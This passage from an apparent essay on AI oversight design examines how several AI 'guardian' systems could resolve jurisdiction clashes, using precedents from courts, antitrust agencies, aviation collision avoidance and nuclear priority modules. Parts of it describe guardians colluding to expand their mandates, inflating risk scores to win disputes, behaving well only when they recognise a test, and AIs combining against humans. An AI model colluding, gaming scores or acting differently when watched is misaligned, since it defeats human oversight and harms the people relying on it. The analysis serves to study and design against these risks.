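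Because the German judges could not give orders to the ECB, they told Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, to stop taking part in the bond-buying programme after three months unless the ECB showed it had weighed the economic side effects. The ECB never replied to the judges directly, but it discussed the side effects at its June meeting, published an account of the discussion, and let the Bundesbank pass documents to the German government and parliament. In July the parliament declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank went on buying bonds.

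The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in June 2021 for breaching the primacy of EU law. It closed them that December, after the German government affirmed that primacy and promised to do what it could to prevent another such ruling. But the government cannot give orders to the constitutional court, which did not withdraw its claim, and the proceedings ended without a decision on which court was supreme.

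Everybody involved wanted a way out, and the German court had provided one by asking for an explanation that the ECB could easily give. The purchases also continued during the dispute, so the disagreement did little harm while it lasted. Guardians could copy the court's approach by saying exactly what would satisfy them. If the training guardian asked for proof that nobody can copy the model out of the data centre, for example, the pathogen guardian might be able to provide it without conceding whose case it was. Letting the disputed activity continue would be harder, because the training guardian considers running the model dangerous in itself.

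### Agencies that negotiate, and regulators that vote

The Federal Trade Commission and the Antitrust Division of the US Justice Department can both investigate most mergers. To avoid duplicate investigations, an agency that wants a case asks the other to leave it alone, a process called clearance. The other usually agrees, often because the agency that asked knows the industry better. If both want the case, they negotiate, and they have reportedly settled some disputes by tossing a coin.

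Negotiation can be slow even between agencies that agree on the law. In its 2007 report, the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress set up to review competition law, said that contested cases around the turn of the century had waited roughly three weeks on average for clearance. The first review period for a merger is usually 30 days, so a dispute could use up most of it before anybody began to investigate. The commission wanted Congress to set a short deadline for clearance.

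The agencies had tried to remove the problem in 2002 by dividing whole industries between them. Senator Ernest Hollings, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled their budgets, objected to the Justice Department getting media mergers. The agencies dropped the agreement within months and went back to bargaining over individual cases. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that they had divided their inquiries into AI companies, with the Justice Department taking the chipmaker Nvidia and the Federal Trade Commission taking OpenAI and Microsoft.

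That split is an example of a competence ruling without a judge. The agencies divided the cases by company, although the companies' businesses are closely connected, with Microsoft investing in OpenAI and both using Nvidia's chips. Bargaining tends to produce divisions that leave each side with something valuable, because these are easy to agree on, but they may not match where the dangers lie.

European data protection authorities settle disputes by vote. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country where a company has its main European base usually leads the case. If other authorities object to its draft decision and the lead authority does not accept their objections, the dispute goes to a board of the authorities' heads under Article 65. The board can also decide which authority is competent when two disagree about where a company's main base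 is. It normally has one month to reach a two-thirds majority, with a possible second month for complex cases. After that, it has two weeks to decide by simple majority, and the chair breaks a tie. Until the board decides, the authorities cannot adopt their own decisions on the matter.

This procedure always produces an answer, which can be very different from what the lead authority wanted. In 2021 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between 30 and 50 million euros, and after the board's decision the fine was 225 million. Most of the board's published decisions, like this one, concern the merits, so Article 65 offers much less evidence about how well the authorities would settle questions of competence.

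A vote is also fairer among 27 national authorities than it would be among three guardians. In Europe, the authorities with a direct stake in a case are usually a small part of the board. Any two of the three guardians would form a two-thirds majority, so every vote would carry the danger Madison described, of two combining against one. If the guardians voted on the data centre, the grid guardian would hold the deciding vote.

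These authorities also have other bodies above them. Congress can change the agencies' powers and budgets. When the European board told the Irish authority to open a new investigation into Meta, the Irish authority challenged the instruction in an EU court and lost in 2025. The dispute between the two constitutional courts is better evidence that authorities can do without a final judge, but it is only one case, and it took 19 months to close.

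### Bargaining and vetoes at the data centre

If the guardians bargained over the data centre, they could probably find something better than either order. For example, the model might keep designing treatments for twelve hours, cut off from the internet, with its output going only to a group of virologists. Suppose the two guardians that claim the run value the possible results as follows, on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

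| Result | Pathogen guardian | Training guardian |
|---|---|---|
| The run continues freely | 10 | 0 |
| The run continues under limits | 8 | 7 |
| The run stops | 0 | 10 |

Both guardians would prefer the limited run to a coin toss between the other two results, which is worth 5 to each. But each will agree to it only if failing to agree looks worse. If the talks fail, the run continues, because the operators have an order to continue and the grid guardian forbids anyone to cut the line. The pathogen guardian therefore gets 10 by refusing to agree and has no reason to accept the 8 it would get from the limited run. If the run stopped whenever talks failed, the training guardian would have no reason to accept its 7.

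Let *p* be the chance that the run continues without an agreement. The pathogen guardian will accept limits if 10*p* is less than 8, and the training guardian will accept them if 10(1 − *p*) is less than 7. A deal is therefore possible only if *p* is between 30 and 80 per cent. The grid guardian could bring *p* into that range by arranging backup power for the hospitals, so that the line could be cut safely. It would then strongly influence the terms, although it never claimed the run.

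AI systems might reach such a deal in seconds, so the American agencies' three-week delays are a poor guide to how long guardians would take. But speed will not help if one guardian benefits from stalling.

Under a mutual veto, no one may act unless every guardian agrees. This is attractive for acts that are easy to identify, such as filling the laboratory's DNA order. Suppose each of three guardians wrongly approves one dangerous order in twenty and wrongly blocks one harmless order in twenty, and their mistakes are independent. Together they let through one dangerous order in 8,000, but block about 14 per cent of the harmless ones. If they always make the same mistakes, however, one dangerous order in twenty gets through, as with a single guardian.

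A veto works less well for the run, because the guardians would have to agree on which act needs approval. If running the model needs approval, the training guardian can block it. If shutting the model down needs approval, the pathogen guardian can block that. A veto preserves whichever option the rules treat as doing nothing, and the guardians mainly disagree about which option that is.

### Guardians that can bargain can also combine

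The chief objection to letting guardians settle their own disputes is that they may do so at people's expense. The training guardian might stop objecting when the pathogen guardian takes control of AI models, if the pathogen guardian lets it act freely in biology laboratories. Both mandates would grow and no guardian would complain, so people who relied on complaints to learn of overreach would get no warning.

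Weingast's approach gives a reason to expect this. Hadfield and Weingast note that the shared rules need to protect only those whose help is essential to enforcing them. If guardians can restrain one another without human help, their rules can be stable without protecting humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make a similar point in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several AIs might respect one another's property and still take everything from people, just as a farmer's neighbours don't think him a thief for taking a hen's eggs. The AIs might inspect one another's minds to check that a promise is honest. They might also merge, or jointly build a successor that they all trust to represent their interests. Humans could not take part in such a deal,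 because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one built to cheat them.

If guardians could do this, dividing their duties would protect people only until the guardians found it worthwhile to combine. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict that several AIs will merge, and they think it is hard to say whether there will be several comparable AIs at all. Their argument is also about systems far more intelligent than people. Guardians only somewhat better than human experts might be unable to verify one another's minds, and nobody has shown that any AI can do so reliably.

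The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that designers can make collusion hard even among very capable systems. Systems collude more easily when they are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and can see what the others do. Having many different systems with conflicting objectives makes collusion harder, as does limiting information to narrow channels or ensuring that one defector can ruin the plan. Drexler was answering the claim that advanced AIs would inevitably collude, so he needed to show only that some arrangements would prevent it, not that every group of AIs would be safe.

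Yudkowsky has replied that if several systems much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, it is rash to assume that people can prevent them from doing so. He has also objected to building AIs that watch for one another's deceptions, because such systems have to become good at thinking about deception. A pathogen guardian wouldn't need that skill to understand viruses, but it would need it to check the training guardian's promises.

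Drexler's reply is harder to apply to guardians in particular, because he had in mind systems that answer questions, often with no memory of earlier ones. Guardians that bargain with and restrain one another need several of the conditions that make collusion easier.

| | What helps guardians restrain one another | What makes collusion hard |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings | Repeated, so that help now earns help later | Single decisions, with no memory of earlier ones |
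| Communication | Enough to make a bargain and check it | Narrow channels |
| Knowledge | Everyone knows what counts as a breach, and knows that the others know | Little shared knowledge of the wider situation |
| Outlook | Similar enough to accept the same rules | Different histories and conflicting objectives |

Designers could compromise by letting guardians bargain only over the case in front of them, in a fixed format that people can read, with no promises about other cases. Separate companies could train the guardians so that the guardians share fewer blind spots. These measures would make collusion harder, but limiting bargains to one case would also remove the long-term dealings that give a guardian a reason to help another resist. People would have to supply that reason some other way, such as by training each guardian to report any breach it sees.

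They could then test whether the guardians still restrain one another by having one deliberately overstep its mandate and seeing whether the others object. But a guardian that recognised the test could object during it and stay silent when another guardian really overstepped.

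## The view that priorities should be fixed before any dispute arises

Engineers who expect two safety systems to give contrary orders can decide beforehand whose order prevails, and build a simple device that applies this priority rule automatically. Such a device cannot trade favours at people's expense, as guardians that bargain with each other might. People who favour a priority rule reject the premise in Hobbes's regress that no ranking fixed in advance can settle disputes.

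The main attraction of fixed priorities is speed. An hour would be quick for a human board deciding on the data-centre run, but a pilot on a collision course has less than a minute. Engineers can also test a ranking on thousands of invented clashes before anyone relies on it, whereas people learn how a judge rules mostly by watching real cases. A ranking can also deal with conflicting commands, which an arbiter who can rule only on competence has to turn away.

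### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over the German town of Überlingen after one crew followed an air traffic controller's order and the other followed its onboard collision-avoidance system. All 71 people on the two planes died.

*Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs the accident to the second. A Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed almost at a right angle.

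Each aircraft had a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and works out how soon they will be closest. At that height it warns the crew when 48 seconds remain and orders a climb or descent when 35 remain. The two aircraft's units coordinate so that one orders a climb and the other a descent.

The controller in Zurich was working alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert and the main telephone system, and a late arrival at another airport kept the controller moving between two screens ten feet apart.

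| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeys. On the Tupolev, a copilot points out the order to climb, but the commander replies that the controller is guiding them down. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend. |
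| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:13 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is on their right. It is on their left. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent while the controller is busy at the other screen. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the order to climb and the collision. They knew their two orders conflicted, because the copilot pointed this out twice, but no arbiter could have ruled on the conflict in that time.

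Each crew did what it had been trained to do. The Tupolev's flight manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing operator's manual followed American advice that put TCAS first. The TCAS manufacturer's guide for pilots called the system a backup to air traffic control, but also stressed that pilots should follow it against a controller's instructions. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, describes the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory too. It also lists among the causes that the controller reacted late and that the air traffic control company had for years let one person work alone at night.

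Sharing a ranking mattered more that night than having the best one, since either ranking would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If both had put TCAS first, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had put the controller first, the Boeing would have stayed level, because the controller had not told its crew to move, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

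The investigators still had a good reason to prefer TCAS. They argued that its order comes only when the other safeguards, including the controller, have already failed, and that checking with the controller could use up the time left to escape. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, changed its procedures so that pilots must follow the TCAS order even when a controller contradicts it.

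That reasoning is harder to apply to guardians. TCAS outranks the controller because it is the last line of defence against the one danger that both exist to prevent. The training, pathogen and grid guardians are each the last line of defence against a different danger, so "the last safeguard wins" does not determine which should prevail.

The accident also shows how a strict boundary can do harm. A German controller in Karlsruhe saw a collision alert and tried three times to telephone Zurich, but the telephone there was not working. The controller could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required controllers to coordinate with the responsible colleague before acting outside their own area. Designers could avoid this problem by letting every guardian warn of dangers outside its mandate and limiting only its power to give orders.

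### Priority modules in nuclear power plants

In a nuclear power plant, several systems may send commands to the same valve or pump. A priority module is a device or piece of software that receives these commands and passes on only the one that ranks highest. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described what it expects of these modules in *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues (HICRc)* (2007), the first version of guidance known to engineers as DI&C-ISG-04. The NRC has since closed that guidance and incorporated it into Revision 4 of its Regulatory Guide 1.152 (July 2023).

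Under the 2007 version, a safety command that puts a component into a safe state overrides every other command. A command that only cancels such a command has lower priority, even if it comes from a safety system, because a fault in that system might have produced it. Once a protective action has begun, the module must not let outside commands or failures interrupt it.

A plant may also have a backup system, built differently from the main digital one in case the digital one fails. A module that handles the backup's commands should be independent of the digital system and work properly whatever state that system is in. Otherwise, one software fault could disable both the main system and the module that passes on the backup's commands. To make tampering harder, engineers should be able to change the module's memory only by physically replacing the memory device.

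Engineers should then test the module by trying every possible combination of inputs and checking every output. If the module's response depends on what happened earlier, they should also try every possible sequence, or justify leaving some out. People should check by hand any tests that a program has generated.

A module for the data centre could meet this standard easily. Suppose each guardian can order the run to continue, order it to stop, or stay silent, and can separately order the power line cut, forbid cutting it, or stay silent. Each guardian then has nine possible combinations of commands, and three guardians have 9³, or 729. If the module also took account of the previous set of commands, there would be 531,441 sequences of two sets, which a computer could still test quickly. Nobody could test an AI judge this thoroughly, because nobody can list every argument and piece of evidence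 it might receive. But testing the module shows only that it applies the ranking correctly, not that the ranking is a good one.

To be independent, the module would have to run on separate computers from the guardians and could not be built from the same AI model as any of them. It would then keep working if all three guardians shared a flaw, although it would still be choosing among three flawed commands.

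The NRC's own guidance includes a hard case, the valves that can seal off some pipes carrying backup cooling water through the containment building. Operators need such a valve open in some accidents, so that cooling water can flow, and closed in others, to keep radioactive material inside. Neither position is safe in every accident, so the rule that safe-state commands come first doesn't determine whether the command to open or the command to close takes priority.

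The NRC left the ranking to the plant's designers instead of setting a general rule. It told them to explain their reasoning in detail and told its reviewers to refer the proposal to experts on the systems involved. Somebody still has to weigh cooling against containment, but specialists can do it over months, with time to correct a mistake.

The run at the data centre is like that valve. The training guardian treats stopping the model as safe, while the pathogen guardian treats continuing it as safe, and which of them is right could depend on the outbreak. The laboratory's DNA order is easier to settle. Holding it for review is usually safer than filling it, so a command to hold could outrank a command to fill, whichever guardian sent it.

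### NASA's Moral Compass

NASA engineers built a more flexible ranking for pilotless aircraft. Their software, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), grew out of a system that stops fighter jets from hitting the ground. That system takes control only when a crash is imminent, steers the jet out of danger, and then returns control to the pilot. This approach, called run-time assurance, lets engineers rely on the simpler software that steps in instead of having to prove that the pilot, or an AI flying the aircraft, will always behave safely.

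Mark Skoog, who led the work on EVAA, said in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single safety monitor covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as the AI it was supposed to restrain. EVAA therefore has separate monitors for hazards such as terrain, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, much as a pilot checks one thing at a time. This is close to the argument for having several guardians instead of one AI Nanny, and it creates the same difficulty, since the terrain monitor may call for a turn towards an aircraft that another monitor is steering away from.

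A component called the Moral Compass settles these conflicts. Each monitor estimates the consequences of not getting control, using a shared set of "rules of behaviour" that gives each kind of harm a weight. The Moral Compass compares these estimates and gives control to the monitor with the highest one. It doesn't examine the hazard itself or look for a compromise.

EVAA's rules put people before property and property before the mission, according to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*. In some circumstances, EVAA may let an unpiloted aircraft be damaged or destroyed to protect one carrying people.

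Flight tests on a small drone began in May 2017. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes a course with a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone, where the route-following software conflicted with the monitors for airspace and ground collisions. EVAA resolved the conflicts by passing control from one to another. The team had not integrated the monitors with each other, to see how they would interact.

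The team planned to use a larger drone, with a wingspan of nearly 15 feet, in the second phase. NASA reports that the pandemic kept the team from completing those flights, so it tested the software on several types of simulated aircraft instead. In one demonstration, an engineer at home flew with a joystick while EVAA intervened whenever it detected a hazard. The project's report, *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), states that EVAA resolved priority conflicts when several hazards needed attention at once, including in situations too complex for humans to handle.

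The idea has since returned to aviation. Shield AI (2025), which makes software for flying military aircraft, says it designed and flight-tested a similar set of monitors, with Skoog's help, to keep AI-flown aircraft within safe limits.

These results are encouraging where engineers can measure the hazard, for example as the distance to a hillside, but they are weaker evidence about guardians, whose scores would depend on guesses about how a virus will spread or what an AI model will do.

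### Avoiding the ground and the other aircraft

The US Air Force faced a similar conflict with fewer hazards. Since 2014, its F-16s have carried an automatic system for avoiding the ground, which had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft by mid-2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Engineers then built a second system to avoid other aircraft. If the two systems worked independently, the second might avoid another aircraft by sending the F-16 into a dive toward a mountain.

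The combined system has a fixed ranking that puts avoiding the ground first, but its designers also gave the air-collision software information about the terrain. Ed Griffin of Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, said the aim was to never command a manoeuvre that would then require saving the aircraft from hitting the ground. His remark appears in Grams Luftfartsblogg's *aw vil fly noen gang kunne fly seg selv* (2016), a Norwegian blog's repost of an Aviation Week article.

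*acas for jagerfly veldig informativt* (2017), from the same blog, Grams Luftfartsblogg, reposts a journalist's account of flying in one of the tests. Two F-16s flew head-on through a gap between two mountains. For safety they stayed 1,200 feet apart in altitude, but the software treated them as if they were at the same altitude. Both aircraft banked right and climbed hard, and the journalist's aircraft passed between the mountain and the other jet. The test pilot explained that they were trying to force the software to choose between avoiding the other aircraft and avoiding the ground, and that the smart decision was to avoid both.

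Guardians could copy this. Before the pathogen guardian ordered the run to continue, it would have to look for a version of the order that also reduced the danger the training guardian guards against, such as one that cut the model off from the internet. The ranking would apply only when no such version existed. The pathogen guardian would need some understanding of AI models, though its mandate could stay narrow.

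The two aviation systems rank the same hazards in opposite orders. The F-16's system puts avoiding the ground first. Skoog's slides on EVAA class a collision with another aircraft as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property. The difference makes sense because an F-16 carries a pilot and EVAA is mainly for aircraft without one. A ranking that works well in one setting can therefore be badly wrong in another that looks almost identical.

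Systems with fixed rankings still need to coordinate. *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft* (Turner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2012) describes a system in which each jet considers three escape manoeuvres at a time. Four jets have up to 81 combinations, and each jet scores all of them separately. If the jets revised their choices too often, delays in the data link would put them out of step and they might choose manoeuvres that clashed, so the software chooses only at intervals. Guardians that revised their orders every second in response to one another could have the same problem, and choosing at intervals would help them too.

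The combined system performed well in the 2017 flight tests but did not enter service because no suitable data link existed to connect the aircraft. The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025) reports that the military version was still in development in July 2025, and that the F-35 programme had deferred a related feature for avoiding civilian aircraft.

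### The highest score wins

EVAA's selection rule is simple enough to write in one line. Let *Cᵢ* be the harm that guardian *i* predicts if it does not get its way, calculated with the shared weights. Control then goes to

*i*\* = arg max *Cᵢ*

which means the guardian with the largest *C*. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100 the training guardian scores 60, the pathogen guardian 85 and the grid guardian 40. The pathogen guardian wins, so the run continues and the line stays up. The decision takes a fraction of a second.

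The rule also gives the training guardian no concession for a score of 60, even though that score may represent a serious danger. The rule cannot choose a run under limits unless a guardian proposes one.

It also compares single scores and never adds them up. Suppose the pathogen guardian's score were 55 instead of 85. The training guardian would then win with 60 and, if the operators refused to stop, would cut the line. That would override two guardians whose scores come to 95, to avoid a harm of 60. Designers could instead choose the action that leaves the smallest total of overruled scores:

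*a*\* = arg min Σ *Cᵢ*, summed over the guardians that action *a* overrules

Adding the scores would keep the run going in both versions of the case. But it might count the same hospital patients twice, once in the pathogen guardian's score and once in the grid guardian's.

Either formula needs a common scale, which is hard to find when some harms are enormous and very unlikely. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, probably more than a short power cut at a few hospitals would cause. A system guarding against a danger that could kill everyone can outscore most others on the basis of a probability that nobody can check.

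### When a guardian inflates its score

If the training guardian reports 90 instead of 60, it beats the pathogen guardian's 85, so the run stops. It also beats the grid guardian's 40, so it may cut the line as well. The pathogen guardian will learn from this and report 95 next time. Before long every guardian will report 100 in every dispute, and the Moral Compass will learn nothing from the scores.

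NASA had little reason to worry about this, since its monitors are simple programs with no stake in winning. But designers will train each guardian to take a particular danger seriously, so it may overestimate that danger without lying. A company whose guardian keeps losing disputes might also retrain it to give higher estimates.

EVAA's shared rules of behaviour are a partial remedy, because under them a monitor cannot choose its own weights. The training guardian would have to report facts, such as the chance that the model escapes, and a published table would turn them into a score. The guardian could no longer simply declare a score of 90, but it could still reach 90 by exaggerating the chance of escape, which may be the number outsiders find hardest to check.

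Outside scoring goes further by having independent systems work out all the scores from evidence the guardians hand over. If there were three of these systems and the module used the median score, one biased scorer could do little damage. For example, scores of 58, 62 and 90 for the training guardian would give 62, and the pathogen guardian would still win. The drawback is that scoring the harms means deciding the merits, so the scorers would be an arbiter, though one that works quickly and shows its arithmetic. They would also depend on the guardians for much of their evidence.

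Penalties would leave the scoring to the guardians, which have the most information. People would check each prediction later and punish any guardian that had exaggerated. But a score predicts what will happen if the guardian loses. When the training guardian wins with its 90, the model stops and nobody finds out whether it would have escaped. Penalties would therefore fall mostly on guardians that exaggerated and lost anyway. If auditors caught one inflated win in twenty and the guardian kept its gain even when caught, the penalty would have to be more than twenty times the gain to deter it. If the guardian believes it is preventing a catastrophe, perhaps no penalty would be large enough.

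A second-price auction might work better than a punishment, and no auditor would have to know the true harm. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, which removes the reason to bid more than the prize is worth. Guardians could bid points that they need for later disputes. To win the run, the training guardian would have to pay 85 points for something it values at 60, so it would do better to bid 60 and lose. The pathogen guardian would then win, paying 60 points for something it values at 85.

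The points system only works if guardians care about having points later, and a guardian that thinks the current case is the last one will use them all. A guardian might also run out of points just before a real emergency. Two guardians could also collude. If the pathogen guardian agreed to report 10, the training guardian would win and give up 40 points, the grid guardian's score, and could under-report in return in a later dispute.

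For urgent disputes, shared weights combined with several outside scorers look like the best of these options, mainly because they don't depend on what guardians want. Auditors could then use the disputes a guardian lost, where its predictions were tested, to see whether it usually overstates its evidence.

### Who writes the ranking

Skoog said that a regulator, or whoever has authority over the place where the aircraft flies, sets the rules for how much each harm should count, rather than EVAA. These rules can change during a flight. Aviation Week's Graham Warwick gave the example of a drone that crosses open country and then picks up local rules on noise and privacy as it enters the airspace over Tulsa.

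Whoever wrote the weights would have considerable power over the guardians, and a follower of Hobbes would call that person the real ruler. If somebody reduced the weight on outbreak deaths by 30 per cent, the pathogen guardian's score would fall from 85 to 59.5, and the training guardian would win with its honest 60, even though nobody had changed a mandate or given an order.

People who fix the weights early have less control over a dispute than an arbiter does. An arbiter already knows the case, but people who set the weights a year in advance know only that some outbreak may one day conflict with some rule about AI models. They can give outbreaks priority in general, but they can't use the weights to favour a friend's data centre. This protection disappears if they can revise the weights during a dispute, so guardians should probably follow the nuclear industry, where changing the module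 means physically replacing a part, rather than the drone that picks up new rules on the way.

Local rules could also conflict across borders. A virus can spread to another country while the data centre working on it stays in one, and the two governments might rank outbreaks and unlicensed models differently. Their guardians would then be like the two crews over Überlingen, each correctly following its own manual. Governments that share a danger would need to share a ranking, even if some of them preferred another.

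Writing the ranking down would also force people to state how many hospital patients they would risk to stop a dangerous model. A court or board that decides each case on its facts can avoid stating that number. Publishing the ranking lets voters object before anybody dies, but it also makes the ranking easier to evade. An operator who knows that outbreak response outranks licensing has a reason to give an unlicensed model some medical work.

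### Cases nobody foresaw

Even the best-tested ranking covers only the situations somebody thought of. Skoog planned to earn trust in EVAA by putting it through many hazardous situations, in simulators and in flight, until the data showed that it followed the rules as reliably as a person would. AI systems could now invent far more of these situations than a test team can, including some that would surprise the designers, but the designers would still have to recognise the right answer to each one.

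TCAS at Überlingen shows how a sound design can fail when people do something its designers assumed they wouldn't. The system can reverse its instructions if they aren't working. But while both aircraft were descending, it instead instructed the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb faster. Those instructions would have worked if both crews had followed them.

Some systems are designed to do nothing when in doubt. Turner and colleagues ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", because pilots would switch off a system that got in their way. If the predicted paths of two jets already overlap, the software requests no manoeuvre, because it might pick a bad combination. During the 2017 test flight, one run ended with neither F-16 manoeuvring because both had entered the exclusion zones around the aircraft. Doing nothing is a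 sensible default when an alert pilot is still flying, but guardians may have no human ready to take over. As with a mutual veto, somebody must also first choose which option counts as doing nothing.

A priority rule handles a clash between systems better than a gap that no system covers, because a gap leaves it nothing to rank. The module would stop a DNA order that no system claimed only if the designers had made holding such orders the default.

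Designers could at least have the module refer a case to a human board when there is a tie, a missing score or a kind of event that is not in its table, with an interim rule to apply until the board decides. This would catch cases that look strange, but not one that looks ordinary. Suppose the model at the data centre began designing a more contagious virus alongside its treatments, and no guardian detected this. The scores would still be 60, 85 and 40, and the module would keep the model running.

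## Whether arbiters gain power over time, and whether they are obeyed

Even a well-tested ranking has to refer some cases to people, and several of the other answers rely on an arbiter from the start. Hobbes would expect that arbiter to become a sovereign. That would require its power to grow over time and the guardians to obey it when it rules against them. Courts that enforce limits on governments have never ruled on a guardian AI, but they have a long record on both points.

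### A large claim in a small case

President John Adams appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace in the last days of his term, but Marbury's commission was among those Jefferson withheld. Marbury asked the Supreme Court to order the new secretary of state, James Madison, to hand it over. As the educational site Annenberg Classroom points out, Chief Justice John Marshall had failed to deliver the commission when he was secretary of state. He wrote the Court's opinion anyway.

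Marshall had good reason to think that Jefferson would ignore an order, so in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) the Court avoided giving one. It held that Marbury had a right to the commission, but that Congress had violated the Constitution by letting him bring this kind of request straight to the Supreme Court. The Court declared that part of the law void and denied Marbury's request, which left Jefferson with no order to defy. It lost the minor power to hear such requests first, but claimed the much greater power to disregard acts of Congress that it found unconstitutional.

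Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison* warns against reading too much into the case. Marshall wrote that judges have a duty to "say what the law is", but he did not write that the duty is theirs alone, and he was mostly restating Hamilton's argument from 1788. The Court was also slow to use its power against Congress. According to Bzdera (1993), in *Comparative Analysis of Federal High Courts*, it invalidated no important federal law until after the Civil War, apart from its attempt in *Dred Scott*.

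An arbiter of guardians could expand its power in the same way. In the data-centre case, it might rule that the clash over the power line is outside its mandate, but add in its reasons that it may cancel any guardian's command it considers disproportionate. Nobody would appeal, because nobody would have lost anything, and a later ruling could cite the remark as settled. Restricting the arbiter to a closed list of answers doesn't prevent this, because the claim is in the reasons. Auditors would have to read rulings that change nothing as carefully as rulings with large effects, such as closing a laboratory.

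### Whether federal courts favour the centre

Brutus predicted that the Supreme Court would enlarge federal power at the states' expense. Many countries now have a court in the same position, between a central government and its states or provinces, so political scientists can check whether his prediction holds for such courts in general.

Bzdera compared nine federal high courts, in the United States, Canada, the European Community, Switzerland, Belgium, Italy, Austria, Australia and West Germany, and concluded that such courts tend to favour the central government. Bzdera explained this mainly by their close ties to that government, which usually has a large say in appointing the judges. But the Privy Council in London, which heard Canada's final appeals until 1949, often sided with the provinces. Bzdera replied that it was an imperial court, and that a weak Canadian government suited the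 Empire. That may be true, but a theory is hard to disprove if its supporters can decide what counts as the centre after seeing the rulings.

For *Courts in Federal Countries*, Aroney and Kincaid (2017) asked experts on 13 countries to describe each country's constitution, courts and main rulings using a common template. The study was exploratory and did not test a particular theory. In 11 of the 13 countries, the highest court can strike down federal laws, and the editors sorted those courts by whether they tend to favor the central or regional governments.

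| Leaning | Courts |
|---|---|
| Clearly towards the centre | Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, United States |
| Mixed, but towards the centre on the whole | Canada, India, South Africa, Spain |
| Balanced | Belgium, Germany |
| Regularly towards the regions | None |

Aroney and Kincaid conclude that nine of the 11 courts lean towards the central government, and that Brutus foresaw the long-term effect of such courts better than Hamilton did. Some of the nine are doubtful. India's court has been friendlier to the states since 1989, and Canada's was friendly to the provinces for much of its history. A stricter count would give five.

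The empty last row is harder to dismiss. If each court that leans were equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all leaning towards the centre would be one in 512 for nine courts and one in 32 for five. These figures overstate the evidence, because courts borrow ideas from one another and the experts were making judgements, not measurements. The two studies are also not independent, since six of Bzdera's nine countries appear in the later book. Nor do they fully agree, since Bzdera's general verdict covered Germany and Belgium, where the later book reports balance.

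The reason courts lean this way is less clear. Canada's central government can appoint Supreme Court judges without consulting the provinces, yet Canada is not one of the five clear cases. In the foreword to Aroney and Kincaid's book, the political scientist Peter Russell argues that a country's politics influence its judges more than the details of how they are appointed. The editors found that courts tend to favour the centre where one party dominates the whole country, as in South Africa and, before 1989, India. In Belgium, where parties are organised by language community, the court is more protective of the regions.

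Some of the movement may not be bias. A study of Canada by Gilbert L'Écuyer, which Bzdera discusses, found the Supreme Court more centralist than the Privy Council had been, but also held that the country's founding statute of 1867 was itself centralist. If so, the Supreme Court was correcting the Privy Council's earlier misreading. Courts may also approve a shift that wars and economic change would have caused anyway. For the same reason, it is hard to attribute the growth in the US Secretary of Defense's power to boundary disputes.

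A court can move a boundary a long way without abolishing it. The American states still have a great deal of power after two centuries under the US Supreme Court, which Aroney and Kincaid class as a clear centraliser. They cite World Bank indices that rank the United States as the ninth most decentralised country and Australia, which has a similar court, as the fifty-fifth.

Guardians would have no central government above them, so the closest equivalent is whoever appoints, trains or maintains the arbiter. If the company that built the pathogen guardian also maintained the arbiter, the record of these courts suggests that the pathogen guardian's jurisdiction would slowly grow, even if nobody intended it.

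Brutus also expected the court to enlarge its own powers, and Mexico's experience partly supports him. People there can challenge state courts' decisions in federal courts on constitutional grounds. The number of federal courts grew with the number of these cases. Every state now has one, its rulings bind the state's own courts, and the highest state courts are in practice no longer the highest.

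### A small bias over many rulings

Suppose an arbiter favours one guardian very slightly, so that this guardian wins 52 per cent of its disputes. Each win moves the edge of its mandate one step outwards, and each loss moves it one step inwards. After 1,000 rulings it will on average have won 520 and lost 480, so its mandate will have grown by 40 steps. In general, if the favoured guardian wins with probability *p*, then after *n* rulings

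average shift = *n*(2*p* − 1)

standard deviation = 2√(*np*(1 − *p*))

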